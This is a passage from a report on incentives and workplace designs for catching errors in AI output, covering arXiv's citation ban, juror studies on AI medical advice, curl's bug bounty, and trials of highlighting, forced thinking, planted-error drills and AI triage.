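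The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a leftover chatbot instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). That standard protects authors from bans based on a faulty AI detector or an ordinary typing error, but it excludes most errors that take a lot of work to find. An author who cites a real paper for something it doesn't say can usually blame a misreading. Authors could therefore avoid a ban by checking that each cited title exists and deleting leftover chatbot remarks, without reading any of the sources.

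Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Suppose 5% of a researcher's unchecked papers would contain an invented reference, and that searching for every title a paper cites takes $50 worth of time and finds every invented reference. If arXiv catches one in ten of the papers with invented references, the search is worthwhile only if a ban would cost the researcher more than $10,000. If it catches half, that figure falls to $2,000.

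ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced in November 2025 that it was rejecting papers with hallucinated references. This gives authors a reason to check their references before the deadline, but if they are rejected, they can submit a corrected version elsewhere. The two large counts of fabricated references described earlier cover papers from before arXiv's ban, so they can't show its effect, but they could serve as a baseline for later counts.

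### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A doctor who misses an AI error may have to pay damages for negligence. The patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and thereby caused the injury. Most legal experts consider the doctor responsible for the final decision even when an AI suggested it, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Following bad AI advice can therefore be negligent, and as AI becomes standard, ignoring good advice could be too.

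In US malpractice trials, juries usually decide what was reasonable. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor whose chosen chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient. The dose was either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

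Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives average ratings, where higher scores mean a more reasonable decision.

| Dose given and AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
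|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against AI advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against AI advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, US participants rated a doctor's choice of dose 1.22 points more reasonable when it followed the AI's advice, whether or not the dose was standard. Choosing the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points. A doctor who wanted to look reasonable therefore gained more by following the AI's advice than by following standard practice.

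In the 2023 US sample, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by only 0.42 points. This may be because people had learned more about AI's mistakes in the intervening years, but the samples also came from different survey companies, and both research teams excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks. The advantage was smaller still among German adults. In all four groups, participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both the AI and standard practice.

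A doctor who notices that the standard dose an AI recommends is wrong for a particular patient may increase their own legal risk by rejecting it, even if doing so makes harm less likely. Suppose following the advice carries a 10% chance of harm and, if harm occurs, a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit. Rejecting it cuts the chance of harm to 5% but raises the chance of losing a lawsuit after harm to 70%. The doctor's overall risk of losing a lawsuit then rises from 3% to 3.5%. Tobia and colleagues note that a large enough difference in the risk of harm should outweigh the legal advantage of following the AI's advice.

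These experiments measured opinions of a short written case. Jurors in a real trial would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together. Most claims settle before a jury decides, but expected verdicts influence those settlements.

### The radiologist's dilemma

A legal penalty can push doctors towards the AI's answer without making them better at spotting its errors. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In the brain case, a little over 56% sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and almost 75% when the AI had found it.

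These results suggest that a radiologist has much more to fear from wrongly dismissing an AI warning than from missing something that the AI missed too. With about 260 people in each group, the fall from 56% to 50% could be chance, but nothing in these figures suggests that using AI gives radiologists a stronger legal reason to look for what it has overlooked. That is a problem for breast screening. In the UK study described earlier, readers using AI found far fewer of the cancers that the AI failed to flag.

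Information about the AI's accuracy also affects how people assign blame. When both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient to about a third. This may be fairer to the radiologist, but it further weakens the legal incentive to catch what the AI missed.

Radiologists can protect themselves from lawsuits by ordering another test whenever the AI raises a concern. Suppose a radiologist thinks a flagged scan has a 0.1% chance of showing a real problem, and missing it would cost the patient $200,000. A $1,000 follow-up test then prevents only $200 of harm on average. But the radiologist could be sued for skipping the test, while patients and insurers pay for it, so liability leads to too much checking in this case.

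Grayson Baird, who works with Bernstein, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that fear of being wrong discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, leaving patients with more anxiety, discomfort and expense. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatry, worried about the legal risk of making an assessment that differed from the AI's. Some hospitals also keep a permanent record of what the AI flagged, according to *Radiologist burnout*. This makes a disagreement easier to prove years later.

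Having radiologists read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result may reduce the penalty for disagreeing with it. In a follow-up experiment, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist wrongly saw no bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI.

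The radiologist made the same mistake and caused the same harm, so participants were responding to how the work was done, as in process accountability. They may have valued the extra reading, or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Two readings could take longer, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but Bernstein and his colleagues expect them to reduce automation bias. The experiment tested only the effect on blame, so a hospital could get the legal benefit from a hurried first reading that catches no more errors.

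### Insurance

Professional insurance pays some or all of the damages when a client or patient sues, which protects victims but weakens the incentive to check. Suppose the pharmacist faced a $500,000 claim for every uncaught error, and her insurer paid all but the first $10,000. If the AI's error rate is 0.1%, her $20 check is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would cost her more than about $21,050, so she would check without insurance but not with it.

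Some insurers have begun to limit cover for AI. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, released optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. These exclusions are for general business liability rather than professional negligence.

Excluding AI-related errors from professionals' liability insurance makes them bear more of the loss, but an injured client may get nothing if the professional can't pay. It also gives professionals a reason to hide their AI use from the insurer. Insurers could avoid some of these problems by instead paying claims only when the professional can show a record of checks. But if that condition were too strict, a missing record could leave the client without compensation.

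### Ending curl's bug bounty

Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, installed on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid bounties for reports of genuine security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the scheme in blog posts including *The pressure*. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, or about $1,150 each. Usually more than 15% of reports had been genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as large numbers of AI-written reports arrived.

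The bounty rewarded people for sending reports without checking them. At a 5% success rate and the average payment, an unchecked report had an expected payout of about $57. The sender lost almost nothing if it was false, because Stenberg's team spent the time disproving it. Checking reports first would only have added to the sender's work, since withholding false ones saved the sender no money.

Other measures had failed. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Reporters he banned could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't stop the flood of reports.

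Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. A refundable deposit might have given people a stronger reason to check their reports. At the figures above, losing a deposit of about $60 for each false report would have made unchecked reports unprofitable on average. Stenberg rejected charging reporters because international payments and refunds would create work and a fee would deter some genuine researchers. Ending the bounty also removed the payment for good reports, though he expected the best researchers to keep sending them.

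At first, the number of reports fell sharply. But curl had also moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub, which may have put some people off. After curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty, the number rose to more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate. Most of the new reports were very good. Another Stenberg post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), says junk was no longer a problem, even though almost every report showed signs of AI use.

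Removing the bounty may have discouraged the worst reporters, but it can't explain the whole change. Other open-source projects told Stenberg that their reports had changed in the same way, which suggests that better AI tools were at least partly responsible. Payment alone didn't cause curl's earlier surge in junk reports either, since projects such as Ruby and Rails also paid bounties and had not seen the same surge.

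The better reports also created more work. Stenberg spent almost all his days checking them, writing fixes and warning users, and he worried about his team's health. The bounty had never been the only reason outsiders could impose work on curl, because genuine reports also took the team's time.

### Bigger penalties or more errors caught

In a simple calculation, doubling a penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being penalized. In practice, catching mistakes more often has an advantage over raising the penalty, because people who hear about their mistakes early can learn how often AI is wrong. Those who are never caught may keep thinking the risk is tiny.

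Research on crime has generally found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The comparison is imperfect because most people who miss an AI error aren't deliberately breaking a rule, but it fits the problem that *Who Checks the Citations?* describes in law. Judges have imposed heavier sanctions after lighter ones failed to deter lawyers, yet courts still apply sanctions unevenly and only after someone finds an error.

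Severe penalties can also make honest people hide what happened. In *Ayinde*, when the court decided how to respond, it considered whether a lawyer had given an immediate, full and truthful explanation. This gives lawyers some reason to admit a mistake.

Heavier penalties for individuals may do little when someone else controls the workload. If an employee needs five hours to check a report but has only one, a larger fine doesn't give them more time. The employee can refuse the work, miss the deadline or submit the report without fully checking it. If the employer profits from the extra output and pays none of the fine, it has little reason to change the schedule.

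The Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed the barrister in *Ayinde*, had very little public funding, a heavy caseload and no practice of checking barristers' citations. The High Court recognised the pressure on the charity but still referred its chief executive to his regulator, because he had responded inadequately when the council's solicitor raised concerns. He later told staff to check every citation from a barrister. This makes errors less likely to get through, but it increases staff workloads unless the charity also hires more people or takes fewer cases.

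As well as holding individual lawyers responsible, the court called on managing partners and heads of chambers (groups of barristers) to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so. That gives the people who assign the work a reason to allow time for checking it. A court could strengthen the incentive by asking how many hours they had allowed, since writing a policy takes a firm almost no effort.

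## Trials of changes to how checking is done

A penalty gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't make checking faster or more reliable. Employers and software designers can change how checking is done. In the rule p × q × L > c, a tool that points to likely errors raises q, the chance that a check finds an error, and lowers c, the effort it takes. Employers and designers can also make users stop and think, test them with planted errors, or decide which cases a person needs to see.

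### Highlighting likely errors

MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on 140 of Accenture's research professionals, using tasks similar to their own work (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). Participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

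*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a trial in which one group saw plain drafts. A second group saw likely errors highlighted in orange, and anything the draft had left out that the prompt asked for appeared in blue below it. A third group saw all of this plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and known sources. The table gives the results.

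| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | | No significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | | No significant difference | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed 31% more errors than people with it in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The article doesn't give the number of errors each group missed, so the gain in detection rate is unclear. The gap may have been smaller in the second summary because the novelty of highlighting wore off or because the two tasks differed.

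The blue list showed omissions on the page, which are usually the hardest errors to find. But it covered only what the prompt had asked for. If the pharmacist never asked about antibiotics, such a tool would not list the missing drug interaction. Even with the list, participants detected only about half of the omissions, though some may have seen a missing item and decided it wasn't worth adding.

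The researchers also left some errors unmarked on purpose, but the article gives no separate result for them. It therefore doesn't show whether highlighting made people more alert in general or drew their attention away from text that wasn't highlighted. A real tool would also miss some errors, and might miss more than the highlights in this trial did, because the trial's tool was hypothetical and people had helped to produce its highlights.

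Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Gosline, who ran the experiment with Accenture, told Stackpole that this suggests overconfidence (*To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). It could also mean that participants followed the orange marks without learning much about errors, in which case their answers were accurate.

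Research on translation gives some support to the main result. In *QE4PE* (2025), people editing machine translations corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted critical errors when the text had highlights. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) found a significant improvement for errors involving negation, which are easy to overlook. Some of its participants complained of false alarms, and some worried that relying on highlights would make them miss errors elsewhere.

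Highlights can also save time by showing where an answer's support comes from. *HoT* (2025) had 63 students check AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and reports that they worked faster when the relevant facts in the answers were highlighted. It also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

### Marking what the model is unsure of

Showing how confident a model is is easier than marking its actual errors, which requires a way to check what is true. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing confidence helps. In the study, 192 people without medical jobs received eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw the model's uncertainty for the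 whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word.

None of the markings improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Time did not differ significantly either. Marking individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Marking each step reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and web searches became less common too. Some people may have used the scores instead of looking at a source.

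The marks themselves are a likely reason the results differed from those of the Accenture trial. Language models often sound sure when they are wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept answers where this happened. Marks based on outside judgement may work better. In the trial with 72 doctors described earlier, those who saw traffic-light ratings from other language models scored higher.

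*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking doubtful passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Methods that compare several answers from the same model can miss a false claim if the model repeats it every time. If the model invents the pharmacist's ninth reference in every draft, the reference will look reliable.

### Making people think before they accept

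Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt users before they can accept an answer. They came from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

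Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well people did on the first decision, which ingredient to remove.

| | Immediate suggestion | Forced thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
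| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The three designs that forced people to think helped them resist wrong AI suggestions, but they still did much worse on the questions with wrong suggestions than people without AI. The designs gave similar results, so making people wait 30 seconds had no clear advantage over letting them click when they were ready. People tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them most.

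Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forced thinking made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people answered about 67% of those questions correctly with forced thinking and 72% without it. If that small difference is real, forced thinking would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a more accurate AI, it would make sense only where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

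Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer work. They showed 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

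People asked to identify assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people asked to consider what might change. But the first group did not do significantly better than people who just clicked to proceed, so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt is better than none. None of the prompts made the tasks feel significantly harder overall.

An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks makes the result harder to interpret. After adjustment, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt, enough to lower a 60% chance of accuracy to about 40%. People also appeared more accurate on tasks that contained errors, the reverse of the unadjusted ranking. The paper may have one of its measures backwards.

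Asking for written reasons has stronger support. In the university experiment by Tao and colleagues, requiring students to give a reason for every decision led them to reject many more of the flawed suggestions.

The extra work has to apply to accepting an answer as well as rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct every figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. Overlooking an error spared them the correction, and the only penalty was any lost bonus. In many workplaces, too, the person who reports a problem often has to fix it.

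Performance bonuses had no consistent effect in this experiment. Because the experiment was much larger than most of the bonus experiments described earlier, this result is a reason to doubt that small payments reliably improve checking. Attitudes mattered more than bonuses, and people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

### Planting errors at work

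The best-known workplace use of planted errors is in airport security. X-ray systems add fake images of weapons to scans of real bags, then tell screeners after they respond that the image was a test. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and gives screeners regular feedback, the combination that helped in the visual search experiments. It is also safe because it doesn't involve real weapons.

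*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes something similar for people who use AI at work. An investigator edits the AI's answers, or secretly instructs it to make a mistake, and sees whether the user notices. The drill covers only problems that the user would solve better alone. This restriction separates overreliance from lack of knowledge, but the employer must first find out what each person can do without AI.

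Results from workplaces that have run such drills with language models are hard to find. Researchers planted errors in many of the trials in this report, including those with doctors, but mostly to measure detection rather than improve it. Drills also carry a risk that airport tests avoid, because a false dose in a patient's note could reach a pharmacy if nobody removes it in time. A hospital would do better to plant errors in practice notes, or to plant them in real notes and hold those notes back until the drill is over.

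Measuring one person's detection rate accurately takes many planted errors. If someone catches 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With one planted error per 50 drafts, they would have to check 1,000 drafts to encounter those 20 errors. If ten people each checked 1,000 drafts, they would encounter 200 planted errors in total, and if they caught 80% of them, the range for the team's average would be about 74% to 85%. Drills can therefore show fairly quickly whether a team's checking works, but they are too imprecise for individuals to be a good basis for one employee's bonus.

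### Deciding which cases people see

If people check less when an AI seems sure, an employer could stop asking them to look at those cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this by asking people whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and could search the web. They earned $0.35 for each correct answer and could win another $20. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

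As the rule predicts, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI's estimate was 50%. The reduced effort did little harm to their judgement. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own opinions. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, better than the AI could do by guessing. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design five ways of dividing the work, then tested them on 2,000 new participants. In the last column of the table, statements decided by the AI count as taking no human time.

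| Division of work | Correct | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimates | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People judge everything and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest and see its estimates | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without its individual estimates | 74.7% | 16.0 |

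The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Letting it decide the cases it was confident about improved accuracy and cut human time by more than half. Showing people its estimates for the remaining cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model with web search. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of statements between Sol and people would send 13.9% to people and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people instead judged every statement after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o's estimates.

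The obvious objection is that nobody would see the AI's confident mistakes. Suppose people get 65% of the statements sent to them right. With either model, the AI would then make about eight errors per 100 statements in cases that no person looks at. Those are about a third of all the errors with GPT-4o, but nearly two thirds with Sol, because Sol makes fewer errors overall. (Some of Sol's apparent errors are really mistakes in the answer key.)

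In the experiment, sending people the cases the AI was confident about wouldn't have solved this problem, because people would have changed more right answers than wrong ones. But the experiment counted every error equally. If the AI is 99% sure of a drug dose and a mistake would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $500. If it is 60% sure of a detail in an internal note and a mistake would cost $20, the expected loss is $8. An employer should send the dose to a pharmacist, provided she is likely to catch an error. Stackpole reports that Accenture does something similar with whole projects. Project owners answer four questions about risk, and higher-risk projects get more oversight.

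Confidence estimates can also become less accurate when the work changes. An employer could detect this by having people check a random sample of the cases with high confidence estimates. Suppose the AI decides 1,000 such cases a week and someone checks 50 of them thoroughly. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the sample will contain five errors on average, and almost certainly at least one. The employer can then see that something has gone wrong, but the check catches only about 5% of the errors.

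The method is also harder to apply to documents than to true-or-false statements, which each have one estimate. The pharmacist's draft contains dozens of claims, and a drug interaction missing from the draft has no estimate.

### Second reviewers and automatic checkers

An extra check helps most when it catches errors that the existing checks miss. For example, a program can search for the title of every reference in a draft, which leaves a person more time to read the sources. But the person may wrongly assume that the program has checked the contents of the sources too.

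Suppose a report contains five invented references and five real ones that the AI has misdescribed. A careful reader catches 60% of each kind, or six errors in total. Adding a program that finds 95% of the invented references raises the total to about eight if the reader stays as careful. If the reader relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors the program leaves, the total is 5.8, slightly fewer than the reader would catch alone.

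People can check less carefully when software is also checking. In a prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed a dangerous drug far more often when the alert software failed to flag it than when they had no alerts. At a software company that He and colleagues studied, human checks became less common as AI reviewers spread, though a shortage of time may explain the decline.

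A tool that flags suspect references can save time even if most of its flags are false alarms. Suppose 2% of references are fabricated and 16% of a tool's flags are correct, as in *HALLMARK*. At a minute per search, checking only the flagged references would take about six minutes for each fabricated one found, compared with about 50 minutes if every reference were checked. Checking only flagged references would still miss any fabricated ones that the tool doesn't flag.

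Evidence that a second human reviewer helps is weaker. Pairs of students in Skitka's simulated cockpit made about as many errors as students flying alone. A second reviewer is more likely to help if the two people check different things, such as sources and calculations.

### Time for checking

No trial seems to have tested whether giving people more time to check AI drafts, by limiting how many each person reviews or by paying for extra hours, helps them find more errors. Reviewers at the software company approved most of the extra code without comment, which may indicate what happens when the amount each person reviews isn't limited.

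A reviewer with five hours a week for careful checking can check 20 drafts at 15 minutes each. If AI raises the number of drafts to 60, two thirds will get less attention or none, whatever the penalty for an error. The employer can pay for another ten hours of checking, accept fewer drafts or decide which ones matter most.

Letting an AI decide some cases could free up part of that time. At the speeds in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people take about 12.4 hours to judge 1,000 statements if they see every one, and about 4.5 hours if the AI decides the cases where it is confident. The roughly eight hours saved would be enough to check about 95 of those cases at five minutes each.

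An employer who pays for checking time also needs to know how people use it, but software that records which sources they open may miss some. In the first stage of the same experiment, participants said they had used an outside source for 64% of statements but clicked the provided search link for only 36%. They may have searched in another window or exaggerated.

The table compares the changes, roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

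| Change | Strength of evidence | Errors it helps to catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI decide confident cases | Strong for short factual statements, untested here on long documents | Those the AI is unsure about | Saves more than half of human time, but confident errors go unseen |
| Highlight likely errors and omissions | Moderate, from one workplace trial and studies of translation | Marked errors and missing items that the prompt asked for | No significant extra time, unless the tool also marks matching text |
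| Require a reason for every decision | One experiment with students | Faulty reasoning and poor suggestions | About three minutes for eight decisions |
| Plant errors and give feedback | Good for visual search, little for AI text | Errors similar to the planted ones | Time to write and remove them, and more false alarms |
| Make users pause or decide first | Mixed | Errors that users can recognise by thinking | Up to 30 seconds a question, and users dislike it |
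| Check references automatically | Mostly indirect | Invented references | False alarms, and readers may relax |
| Show the model's own uncertainty | One trial, with no gain in accuracy | None shown | No significant extra time, but some users open fewer sources |
| Add a second human reviewer | Weak, with no benefit in simulated flights | Depends on how they divide the work | Up to twice the reviewing time |
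| Limit workloads or pay for checking time | No direct trial | Probably those that take longest to find | More paid hours or less output |
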